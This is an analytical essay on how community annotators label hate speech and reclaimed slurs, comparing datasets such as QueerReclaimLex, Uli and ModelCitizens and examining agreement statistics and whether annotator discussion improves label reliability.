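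Removing sentences on which two annotators contradict each other does not reliably remove the contested ones. Suppose the community would split evenly over a sentence and nobody is unsure. Two randomly chosen members would give the same answer half the time, and the sentence would stay in the dataset and appear unanimous. Six randomly chosen members would all agree only about 3% of the time. Dorn and colleagues write that it is unclear how many members must find a use harmful before it counts as harmful, and they hope to repeat the work with more annotators.

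Judging by the published scores, the annotators labelled only about 15 of the 464 sentences with an obvious in-group author as harmful, so changing a few labels can change a model's score a lot. Mistral, a small language model from 2023, had the best result. It flagged about 26 sentences, 5 of them correctly, for an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed harm, of 0.24. If the annotators had called five more of the flagged sentences harmful, the score would have been 0.43. The false alarms are a more reliable finding, because GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, flagged well over 200 of the 464 sentences, far more than any plausible change in the labels could justify.

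### SLAyiNG: one main annotator and a private file

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and the subtitles of queer films and television shows. Annotators had to decide whether each sentence used the slang sense of a word, whether it was harmful, and whether its author belonged to the group the word refers to. The slang sense of "read", for example, is to point out somebody's flaws, but the word mostly refers to reading. The guidelines borrow much of QueerReclaimLex's definition of harm but drop the condition that the author be an outsider.

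Three of the paper's authors developed the guidelines, and the paper does not report how they identify. In a pilot with 25 sentences, pairs of them agreed on 75% of answers about the slang sense, 78% about harm and 53% about the sentence's author. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to 81%, 88% and 75%. With 25 sentences, one changed answer moves a pair's score by four percentage points, so only the last increase is large. That question concerns what a sentence implies about its author, and people can adopt a common rule for reading such hints.

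One of the three, the principal annotator, then labelled most of the data alone, in batches of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,748 sentences. All three labelled smaller batches as a check, settled disagreements by majority vote, and dropped sentences without a majority.

Veloso and colleagues removed the sentences that the annotators considered harmful and put 3,405 harmless ones in the public version of the dataset. Another 121 were in-group speech that might or might not be harmful. These went into a private version that other researchers can request, so the doubtful cases can still be studied, unlike the sentences missing from QueerReclaimLex.

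Volunteers from the queer community then labelled samples of the data. They worked alone and were not asked to agree with each other or with the principal annotator. They rarely found harm in the public sentences, and they judged most of the private ones they saw to be harmless. This suggests that the principal annotator was more cautious than the community and may have thrown out some friendly uses of slurs as harmful. The volunteers' check could catch hateful sentences that had slipped in, but it could not restore reclaimed slurs mistaken for hate, which is the error that datasets of this kind exist to prevent.

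Cohen's kappa between the volunteers and the principal annotator was 0 for harm, despite their high agreement, because the dataset contained only sentences with the same label. If the principal annotator clears all 100 sentences in a sample and a volunteer clears 95, they agree on 95%. The agreement expected by chance is also 95%, since anyone who clears everything will agree with this volunteer that often. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

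Veloso and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, it takes chance agreement to be twice the product of their average shares. Here the shares are 0.975 and 0.025, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.049, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.049), or about 0.95. The same answers can score 0 or 0.95 depending on the coefficient, so agreement figures from different projects are comparable only if they use the same one.

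### Three slurs, 21 annotators and no reconciliation

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, extended the questions from QueerReclaimLex to three communities. They recruited LGBTQIA+, Black and women annotators through organisations for people who work in AI, and asked them to judge posts containing the f-word, the n-word (a slur for Black people) or the b-word ("bitch"). The 100 posts for each slur came from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets. Six people judged all the f-word posts, six the n-word posts and nine the b-word posts.

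The annotators received no training, because the researchers believed people from these organisations already understood the importance of careful annotation. The instructions defined "derogatory" and two kinds of reclamation, but not hate speech. "Pride" reclamation turns a slur into an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer", while "insular" reclamation keeps it as a sign of camaraderie among members. The researchers told annotators to answer from their own lived experience and not as representatives of their communities, and nobody reconciled the answers afterwards.

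The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each question.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is this, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Who is the target? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the main context, such as a quotation or sarcasm? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Is there a second context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
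| Should a moderation system report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should it report the post, if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

No value is above 0.33, about half of the 0.667 that Krippendorff asks for. Merging the two kinds of reclamation into a single "reclaimed" label hardly improved agreement, with alphas of 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Yet developers often want a plain yes or no. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to detect whether Italian, Spanish and English posts reclaim a slur. A second version of the task adds the users' biographies. These may supply the speaker's missing identity, but they cannot settle what counts as reclaiming.

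The alpha of −0.06 for n-word posts by outsiders is surprising, because both of the n-word annotators who gave interviews thought that only Black people should use the word. People who share that belief can still disagree about whether software should report every outsider who uses the word or only those who are hostile. If half of the annotators reported every post and half reported none, alpha would be about −0.2, so even a partial split could push it below zero.

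Some disagreements came from cultural knowledge. One post used the b-word for women and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade* in 2016, and another thought it was nonsense. The two readers, a study participant and apparently one of the paper's authors, discovered the difference only when they talked after the labelling. Other posts used the f-word to mean cigarettes, as British and Australian speakers do.

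The seven annotators interviewed, out of 21, differed in ways that missing information could not explain. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they felt it belonged mainly to cisgender gay men. This annotator was therefore part of the LGBTQIA+ community but outside the group they associated with the slur. Another interviewee thought that harm depended on intent and that "any word really" could cause it. Those who discussed the b-word had first encountered it as a misogynistic insult and only later, at college or online, as a friendly term. They also thought that older speakers use it mostly as an insult and that younger speakers more often use it in a reclaimed way.

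Some annotators declined to judge. The b-word annotators left about 12% of the required answers blank, compared with 4% for the f-word and under 1% for the n-word. One was uncomfortable labelling posts that also named or insulted groups the annotator did not belong to. Others did not know how to label a post about an actual dog. Alpha ignores blanks, so it leaves out the view that somebody else should decide, which would also be hard to express in a consensus label.

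Chance and colleagues conclude that community membership is not enough to produce a reliable gold standard, and that researchers should treat disagreement as information about the community. Their evidence supports the first claim if it means membership alone. They did not test whether members would agree after training or with a shared definition of hate speech, and they had no outsiders label the same posts for comparison. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators who were not recruited for their identity had agreement scores of 0.15 to 0.20 without detailed criteria, about the same as the community members. The open-ended question may therefore explain the low agreement as much as the communities do.

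### Why the two slur datasets disagree about disagreement

LGBTQIA+ annotators deciding whether to report an f-word post did much the same job as QueerReclaimLex annotators, and both projects recruited through Queer in AI. Yet the coefficients were 0.17 and 0.24 in one study and 0.80 and 0.60 in the other. Nobody has tested why, so the explanations here are inferences from the designs of the two studies.

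The coefficients exaggerate the gap. The later study's published totals are enough to estimate its raw agreement. When the author was in-group, annotators wanted to report the f-word post in 171 of 594 answers, or 29%. Two answers picked at random would differ 2 × 0.29 × 0.71 = 41% of the time. An alpha of 0.17 means that actual pairs of answers differed 83% as often, or 34% of the time, so they agreed about 66% of the time. The other estimates use the same method.

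| | Agreement, in-group author | Agreement, out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| QueerReclaimLex (published) | 83% | 69.5% |
| F-word (estimated) | 66% | 63% |
| B-word (estimated) | 61% | 63% |
| N-word (estimated) | 70% | 47% |

For out-group authors, agreement differs by only about 7 percentage points between QueerReclaimLex and the f-word posts, even though QueerReclaimLex annotators chose from three answers instead of two, which normally makes agreement harder.

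QueerReclaimLex's kappas also look too high for its raw agreement. If both annotators use three labels in similar proportions, chance agreement is at least one third. With 83% observed agreement, kappa can then be at most (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.75, but the published figure is 0.80. If the annotators labelled four in five in-group sentences not harmful, the limit falls to about 0.5. The published values may come from a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one person answers "harmful" and the other "uncertain", or from a calculation that leaves out the 88 removed sentences. An unweighted coefficient that included those sentences would probably bring the two studies' agreement scores closer together.

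The definition is the most likely reason for the rest of the gap. QueerReclaimLex's definition nearly determines the answer for in-group authors, which is where its advantage in raw agreement is largest. In the later study, annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report a post as hate speech, which also depends on how much they trust such systems. One interviewee had lost a Facebook Marketplace account over the word "trans" in their profile. Someone with that experience might consider a post hateful and still not want software to report it.

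The results within the later study only partly fit this explanation. The instructions defined "derogatory", and agreement was generally highest on whether a use was derogatory. But the instructions also defined the two kinds of reclamation, and annotators hardly agreed on those. Some found it hard to imagine any reclaimed use of certain posts, or to tell the two kinds apart in a short text, and a definition doesn't help when the text lacks the information annotators need to apply it.

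The texts differed too. Every QueerReclaimLex template began as a non-binary user's tweet that looked harmless to the researchers, so "not harmful" was the natural answer for an in-group author. The later study mixed posts that Detoxify had scored as toxic and non-toxic, from many kinds of writers, including material from hate speech datasets. But swapping different slurs into a template can produce sentences that nobody would write, which should lower agreement.

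The number of annotators probably matters less than it seems to. Alpha compares pairs of labels, so going from two annotators to six does not automatically lower it, though unanimity becomes much rarer. A larger panel is also more likely to include someone like the trans interviewee, whose relation to the word differs from everyone else's.

### What a discussion would have added and hidden

If the two readers of the *Lemonade* post had talked before labelling it, one could have told the other about the album. Discussion could also have produced rules, such as whether an outsider who quotes a song lyric is using the slur or only mentioning it. In QueerReclaimLex, annotators could have discussed the 88 contradictory sentences and given each either a label with reasons or a "No consensus" label, so that users would at least know which sentences remained disputed.

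But a company that saw only one agreed label, "report" or "do not report", would not know how closely the Black annotators of the n-word had split over posts by outsiders. They wanted to report the post in 54% of their answers, and pairs of them agreed less than half the time. If five gay men and one trans woman had to agree on a label for the f-word, it would probably reflect the men's relation to the word, and her reason for seeing it differently would be lost unless somebody wrote it down.

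Asking for agreement would also have changed the task. Chance and colleagues wanted each person's own reaction, but people who have to settle on one label must work out an answer for the group. Philosophers dispute whether a group has a single view to find. One interviewee expected that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response" to the f-word. Two people can explain such responses to each other without either being mistaken.

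Interviews after labelling are a useful compromise because they collect annotators' reasons without pressing anyone to change an answer. But the annotators do not hear one another. Someone who missed the reference to Beyoncé will not learn of it unless the interviewer mentions it, and the label will stay the same.

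## More annotators from the community in place of discussion

A project can also deal with disagreement by collecting answers from many community members, most of whom never meet, instead of having two or three talk until they agree. Three projects did this, one with activists in South Asia and two with American crowd workers. They involved far more people than the discussion panels did, but not many more per post.

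### Activists who talked first and then labelled alone

The Uli dataset contains about 23,000 Twitter posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, labelled for gendered abuse. Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group, and the Center for Internet and Society made it for a browser plug-in that hides abusive posts from its users. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports eighteen annotators, all activists and researchers who had faced or studied such abuse. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that twenty started and sixteen stayed to the end. The counts probably differ because some people left partway through and the project kept their labels.

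The community influenced the project before anyone labelled a post. In 2021 the team held interviews and focus groups with more than thirty activists and researchers, who also supplied slurs to search for. They were willing to let the tool hide too much, since it would change only what its own users saw. This led to a broad definition of abuse, which might not suit a platform deciding what to delete for everyone.

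Four team members of marginalised genders (the project's term covers women and LGBTQIA+ people) then labelled small batches for three months. They reduced a long list of categories to two questions, whether a post was gendered abuse and whether it was explicit or aggressive. Once their agreement exceeded 0.3, they brought in the activists.

The activists trained in pairs. Each pair labelled 100 posts, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and repeated this two or three times. Some had misread the guidelines, but others had imagined different contexts for the same post. The project had removed user names, so nobody could see whom a reply addressed. The team therefore split the first question in two, asking whether a post was gendered abuse if it was not directed at a person of marginalised gender, and whether it was if it was directed at one. An insult that doesn't mention gender could count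 as gendered abuse only in the second case. Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2022), a newsletter from two months before the main labelling began, already describes a similar split, so the pairs may have refined an existing idea.

After training, the activists labelled alone. They could skip any question, and the project asked for a note if they skipped all three. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the posts that several people labelled.

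| Question | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered abuse if not directed at a person of marginalised gender? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Gendered abuse if directed at one? | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Explicit or aggressive? | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Agreement was lowest on the second question in all three languages. Annotators knew from its wording whom to imagine, but they still had to decide which insults become gendered when a woman receives them. The higher agreement in Tamil is surprising because one Tamil annotator, Dharini Priscilla, explains in Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) that Tamil slurs change from city to city. The way posts were chosen may explain the difference. Half of the English and Hindi posts came from the middle range of scores from existing classifiers, where borderline cases are likely, while the Tamil posts came from just two broad bands.

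The counts for individual annotators point to a problem that a later meeting might have revealed. A post that is gendered abuse when not directed at a woman should normally also be abuse when directed at one. But in 1,035 of the 6,991 cases where an annotator answered the two questions differently, the annotator marked the post as abuse only when it was not directed at a woman. One Tamil annotator gave this unexpected combination 234 times and the expected one only 29 times. This person may have confused the two questions, which would be easy to do because the paper's own definitions of them appear to be swapped.

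Arora and colleagues released every annotator's answers instead of a single agreed label. They still needed one label per post to train and test classifiers. About four in five posts had only one annotator, and they used these for training. They used the rest for testing and treated the majority's label as the correct answer. In the competition that Vaidya and colleagues later ran, each test post had three labels.

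Most of Uli's training labels therefore record one person's judgment, without a vote or discussion. The extra annotators allowed the project to cover more posts, but didn't add more opinions on each one. Their standards also varied. Of the posts that one Tamil annotator considered abusive towards a person of marginalised gender, the same annotator judged 42% not to be gendered abuse otherwise. For another Tamil annotator, the figure was 5%. Part of the gap may come from their labelling different batches, but it is so wide that they probably also understood the questions differently. A classifier trained on the data learns from both annotators' labels.

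### Comparing members with outsiders

Uli had no annotators from outside the community, so it cannot show what difference being a member made. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with three pools of American crowd workers: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned LGBTQ people.

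Overall, the pools differed only slightly. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and not clearly different from the African American pool's. The largest gap was on threats, where the control pool's odds were 29% lower than the African American pool's. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to see comments as insults.

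Small overall differences can hide large ones on single comments, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. One commenter pointed out that a news story hadn't mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters found this comment toxic, and none of the control raters did. Four of the five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did.

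On about 12% of comments, a community pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of comments with equal averages. Goyal and colleagues conclude that projects should consider community raters for comments about identity. This is sensible, but some of the 12% must be due to chance. If ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the averages of two groups of five raters from the same pool would differ by at least a point on roughly one comment in ten. The link with identity does not rule out chance, because people may disagree more about such comments whatever their background. Randomly shuffling the released ratings between pools would show how much of the difference is real.

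Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison in *ModelCitizens* to eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They recruited 828 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The 6,822 posts were machine-generated statements about these groups, many with an invented Reddit conversation around them. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated how toxic each post was to the group it mentioned, on a scale from 1 to 5. The question suits in-group annotators better, since out-group annotators have to guess how other people would react.

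In-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and out-group annotators more often saw toxicity. They rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than in-group annotators did, but posts about Asian people as less toxic. Annotators are therefore not always quicker to flag hate against their own group, although the finding that Munir and colleagues report might suggest that they are. Out-group annotators may be more cautious, or they may not know which remarks members of the group find harmless.

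Chance affects the 27.5% too. If 30% of people find a post toxic, the majorities of two randomly chosen groups of three will differ about a third of the time. The differences in average direction are better evidence because they are based on thousands of ratings.

Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. These figures combine in-group and out-group annotators, so they cannot show whether members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. The low agreement about reclaimed slurs is a reason not to assume they did.

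Suvarna and colleagues used only the in-group ratings as ground truth and counted a post as toxic if its score was above 3. They chose this cut-off because it gave the highest agreement, so it may not be the point where members think harm begins. They also don't explain how they combined three ratings into one score. Ratings of 5, 3 and 3 average 3.67, which makes the post toxic, but under a majority vote the same post is harmless because only one rating is above 3.

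The researchers trained the same small language model on three versions of the labels to see what difference in-group labels made. They tested it on 669 other posts, using in-group labels as the correct answers.

| Training labels | Matches with in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| In-group and out-group combined | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Training on out-group labels alone produced 8 of the 10.9 points of improvement. Replacing them with in-group labels added the other 2.9 points, or about 19 posts, and the results for combined and in-group labels differed by only two posts. The test also favours in-group training, because in-group annotators supplied the correct answers. It suggests that outsiders' labels are a fairly good substitute for members' own labels when predicting how members would label a post, but it can't establish whose labels are right.

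### A large pool is not a large panel

| Project | Annotators | Community labels per post | When annotators could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uli | About 18, across three languages | One for most posts | During training |
| Goyal and colleagues | Three pools of crowd workers | Five from each community pool | In an optional chatroom, meant for support |
| ModelCitizens | 828 | Three | No discussion reported |

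Although ModelCitizens had 828 annotators, only three members of the relevant group judged each post, the same number as in an AUTALIC team. The larger pool mainly limits how much one person can affect the whole dataset. Each AUTALIC annotator labelled 800 sentences, so one annotator's unusually high threshold would affect a third of the dataset, while the average ModelCitizens annotator rated only about 50 posts. Unusual thresholds should partly cancel out across thousands of posts, but the label on any single post may still depend on which three people judged it.

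Recruiting more people does not guarantee a cross-section of the community either. Nine in ten of the Jewish in-group annotators in ModelCitizens were men. Some communities are hard to recruit from in large numbers. Chance and colleagues wanted 15 annotators for each of the three slurs they studied and offered a $45 gift card. Of the 54 people who applied, 21 finished.

Silent ratings are much cheaper than discussion. ModelCitizens paid at least $16 an hour for sessions of about 25 minutes, or roughly $6.70 a session. If everyone did one session, a rating cost about 14 cents and three in-group ratings about 40 cents. A five-minute discussion between three people at the same rate would cost $4, which would pay for about 30 more ratings.

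Whether extra ratings would be worth more than discussion depends on why people disagree. Suppose everyone in a community understands a post equally well, but 60% find it demeaning and 40% don't. If three members are chosen at random, most of them will hold the minority view 35% of the time. With 33 members, this falls to about 12%. The vote count will also usually show that opinion in the community is divided, whereas a label that three people agree on after discussion won't.

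Suppose a post contains a phrase that is demeaning only to people who know its history, and one member in five knows it. Three people voting by majority will label the post demeaning about 10% of the time, and 33 people almost never will. But there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three knows the history and could explain it to the others. If the explanation convinces them, discussion works far better than even a large vote. Priscilla's point about Tamil slurs suggests that such local knowledge is common, and a yes-or-no label doesn't pass it on.

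Spreading the work across more annotators exposes more people to abuse, but each person reads less of it. About 40% of ModelCitizens posts were toxic, so an average annotator read about 20 toxic posts. Two people labelling the whole dataset would each read about 2,700, and would then have to discuss some of them. Uli's annotators, many of whom had been targets of abuse, labelled about 1,900 posts each. The larger pool is probably safer if the harm builds up with repetition, though even one post can upset somebody who has been through something similar. Goyal and colleagues tried to limit the harm by choosing comments so that a classifier rated no more than 30% of them as toxic. They also told raters that the study was using their identities.

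Finally, adding annotators doesn't remove the majority vote. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotions in tweets written in African American Vernacular English, set its reference labels by a "community-informed majority vote" among in-group annotators only. This prevents outsiders from outvoting members, but a majority of members can still outvote the rest. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a group's score doesn't show the range of views within it. Goyal's team avoided the problem in training by using the share of raters who found a comment toxic, so a comment that one rater in five found toxic was labelled 0.2. Uli also preserves objections by keeping each annotator's labels separate, but only a fifth of the posts were labelled by more than one person.

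Neither a share nor a separate label records the objector's reasons. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a way to collect them without a meeting. Annotators work alone, write at least 50 words to justify each label, and rate how relevant their identity or experience felt to the post. This takes more effort than clicking a label, and the annotators still don't learn from each other. A project could add a second round in which they read one another's reasons and may change their labels. This would spread knowledge that few of them have, without requiring anyone to agree.

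## What discussion does to the reliability of labels

Annotators usually agree more after hearing each other's reasons. The higher agreement is poor evidence that other people would choose the same labels, or that the same people would choose them again a month later, but some projects report it as evidence that their labels are reliable.

### Three things called reliability

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three properties that can all be called reliability.

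| Property | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The same annotator labels the same texts again later | Carla still calls the train sentence "not ableist" next month |
| Replicability | Other annotators label the texts independently, using the same written instructions | Three new autistic annotators choose the same labels as Ana, Ben and Carla |
| Accuracy | Somebody compares the labels with a standard that people already trust | The labels match an accepted answer key |

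Accuracy would be the best evidence of reliability, but trusted standards to measure it against are rare. Community projects usually have none, because the panel's labels are meant to become the standard. Krippendorff therefore recommends testing replicability, which he considers stronger evidence than stability because it detects differences between people as well as each person's own inconsistency.

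Annotators in a reliability test must rely only on the written instructions and must not communicate about the task. Krippendorff warns that agreement becomes deceptively high if they discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. He also wants annotators to be freely replaceable. A community panel can meet this second condition if other members of the community could take its place, even if outsiders could not.

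Agreement measured after a discussion does not establish any of the three properties. If Ben changes his label to match Ana's, the project has two labels but only one judgment, and if the rules require consensus, kappa will be 1 whatever the labels are. The agreement isn't evidence of stability either, since Ben has given two different answers about the same sentence. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, because two people can easily agree on a wrong answer.

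Annotators are often inconsistent even when nobody tries to persuade them. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked crowd workers who spoke German and English whether 96 posts were hateful, then asked again two to eight weeks later. The 22 workers who passed the attention checks gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. They saw half of the posts in the other language the second time, but this did not make their answers less consistent. The majority label of the whole group stayed the same 88.4% of the time, though a panel of two or three would gain less stability from pooling its answers.

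The study also happened to test replicability. The two annotators who originally labelled the posts had reported almost perfect agreement. The new workers used the same definition of hateful language, but their majority label matched the original on only 71.7% of posts, with a kappa of 0.44. The posts were often about American politics, so the new workers may have lacked knowledge that the original pair shared. If so, the written definition was not enough to reproduce the labels.

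### A reported kappa of 0.92

Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, built a dataset of sentences from reviews of scientific papers. They counted a sentence as toxic if it was, for example, a personal attack or a criticism that the authors could not use to improve their paper. Three senior researchers separately labelled the same 50 sentences, and their pairwise kappas were 0.74, 0.52 and 0.34. After a discussion, the two who agreed most labelled another 300. Their kappa was 0.60 before they discussed these sentences and a reported 0.92 afterwards.

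Only the 0.60 measures agreement between independent judgments, and it overstates how well annotators typically agree, because the project had chosen the pair for their high agreement. Discussing the first 50 sentences also did not appear to make the pair judge new ones more alike. The best pair had started at 0.74, but with so few sentences the drop to 0.60 could be chance.

The 0.92 itself is doubtful. After discussion, the pair agreed on 277 of the 300 sentences, or 92.3%. About 42% of the final dataset is toxic, so chance agreement was probably about 0.42² + 0.58² = 0.51, which gives

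κ = (0.923 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.84

The published figure may therefore be the raw percentage. By the same estimate, a kappa of 0.60 means the pair initially disagreed on about 60 sentences and settled more than half of them through discussion.

Luo and colleagues dropped the 23 unsettled sentences, so the two annotators agree on everything they contributed to the final dataset. One dropped sentence was "While the selected baseline is important, it is not sufficient." One annotator found it unconstructive because it did not explain what was missing, and the other found it harmless.

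The discussion produced two rules that other people could test. Under one, criticism without reasons or helpful suggestions is unconstructive and therefore toxic. The annotators applied this rule to "The technical contribution of the paper is limited." Anyone can follow the rule consistently, but many scientists would probably not call that sentence toxic, so consistent labels would not show whether the rule is right.

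### Two panels that each agree completely

Suppose that two panels of autistic annotators separately label the same 100 sentences. Each panel discusses its disagreements until everyone in it agrees. On 48 easy sentences, both panels choose the same labels. The other 52 are contested, like the 52 that divided the two autistic annotators in *Algorithmic Fragility*. If each panel's decision on a contested sentence is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the panels will match on about half of them:

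48 + 0.5 × 52 = 74

Both panels could report a kappa of 1 among their own members. But if each panel calls half of the sentences ableist and the two panels' labels match 74% of the time, the kappa between the panels is only (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48.

The panels might do better than this. If four panels in five would settle a given contested sentence the same way, two panels would match on it with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and they would agree on about 83 of the 100 sentences. If discussion always uncovered a decisive fact, they would agree on all 100. Agreement within each panel would be perfect in all three cases, so a project cannot use it to tell which case applies.

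Adding a newcomer to an existing team is a rough version of the two-panel test. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), psychology professors and doctoral students looked for stigma in news articles and Reddit posts. They settled their disagreements by discussion and used those disagreements to refine the rules. In the third round, a new annotator joined two returning ones.

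| Pair in round 3 | Same label | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| The two returning annotators | 69% | 0.49 |
| Newcomer and first returning annotator | 54% | 0.08 |
| Newcomer and second returning annotator | 55% | 0.11 |

The newcomer found stigma in two-thirds of the texts, while the returning annotators found it in 30% and 25%. The newcomer did not share whatever standard the others had learned from their earlier discussions, but this is only one person, who may have had an unusually low threshold. The returning pair had also agreed on 68% of texts in the previous round, so discussion had not visibly brought them closer, though later rounds may have contained harder texts. The rise in agreement during the label redesign in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* may likewise not extend to newcomers.

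### Experiments on tasks with right answers

An answer key makes it easier to test whether discussion improves accuracy. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, gave 316 crowd workers one of two tasks. In the factual task, workers decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Official guidelines supplied the correct answer for 25 of the 40 sentences. In the other task, workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Earlier annotators had split three to two on all 40 reviews.

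The experiment had four stages, an hour apart:

1. Workers labelled texts alone and highlighted their evidence.
2. Software put them into groups of three with one dissenter for each disputed text. They explained their labels in a text chat, under pseudonyms.
3. They discussed the text again, then each privately chose a final label or "irresolvable".
4. They saw one another's final answers and explained why they had or hadn't changed their minds.

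Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion. One simply labelled the texts again, and the other first saw how people had voted. On the factual task, only the workers who had talked became significantly more accurate, so the benefit seems to come from exchanging arguments. But the researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the scores, which may have removed some doubtful answers and made discussion look more effective.

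The form of the discussion matters too. In *Cicero* (2018), workers learned how to argue before they discussed their answers over several turns. On a word-association task, their average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The published version, *Cicero* (2019), reports a gain of 16.7 percentage points on finding stated relations in text, the same type of task as Schaekermann's factual one. Earlier systems, which gave workers little chance to answer each other, had gained only 6.8 points.

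These averages can hide many discussions that make answers worse. In *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), 107 groups of two to five people worked on three chess puzzles each. Players chose one of five moves alone, discussed the puzzle, then chose alone again. A chess program ranked the moves, with the best worth 1 point, the second-best half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552, but the group's score improved in only 157 of the 321 discussions. It stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114.

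A chess program can identify the 114 discussions that did harm, but a team labelling ableist language has no similar check, so it could not tell whether a discussion had corrected an error or introduced one.

In an ordinary annotation project, a meeting may have only a modest effect. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes five political science students who labelled parts of French citizens' contributions to public consultations as statements, premises or solutions. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss difficulties, and the fifth received a written report. Median accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.77, but mean accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, which suggests the benefit was uneven. The study had no comparison group, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

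### Which disagreements discussion can settle

Schaekermann and colleagues asked their workers why they thought people had disagreed. Groups were less likely to settle a case if members considered it subjective, blamed an unclear definition or saw contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of settling a case were about 12% as high when everyone in the group called it subjective as when nobody did, and about 23% as high for unclear definitions and contradictory evidence. However, the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and some may have decided that a case was subjective because they had failed to agree.

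Groups did not settle significantly fewer disagreements about sarcasm than about the factual sentences. People can evidently agree on a question that has no clear right answer, so agreement is not evidence that a question has one.

The workers' comments show that discussion is good at correcting oversights and misread guidelines. One worker reread a review and realised that the whole thing was a joke. A group settled another case by going back to the definition of "lived in". In such cases, a different group would probably reach the same answer.

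Discussion can also spread knowledge that only one person has. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), annotators met weekly while labelling news comments. One found that having an Asian-American background and having lived abroad helped with comments about Hawaii and Japan. But someone in the group has to have the knowledge. When Schaekermann's workers thought a case needed more expertise, the answer they agreed on was more likely to be wrong.

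In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether the results of a discussion could help people who had not taken part. They asked crowd workers to rate 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity and 50 pairs of words for similarity. Each worker marked a range of acceptable ratings. A wide range meant the worker was unsure, and ranges that barely overlapped meant workers disagreed. Other workers discussed their disagreements and wrote general guidelines. A new group then rated the same items using those guidelines.

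Disagreement fell by 11.2% for toxicity and 22.2% for word similarity on the most disputed tenth of items, but did not change significantly across all items. Each tenth contained only five items, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time. Some of the fall could come from this, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because a different group who saw extra context instead of guidelines showed no significant fall in disagreement on the same items.

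The guidelines may have been too narrow or too vague to help more widely. One was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which applies to few comments. Another was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but people still have to decide what is condescending. The basic payments to the 40 discussants came to $800 for 11 guidelines, or about $73 per guideline.

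For comments that individual workers found hard to judge, showing the comment being answered was more useful, reducing uncertainty by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth. A project should therefore look for missing context before calling a meeting, since discussion can't supply information that none of the annotators have.

### How discussion can mislead

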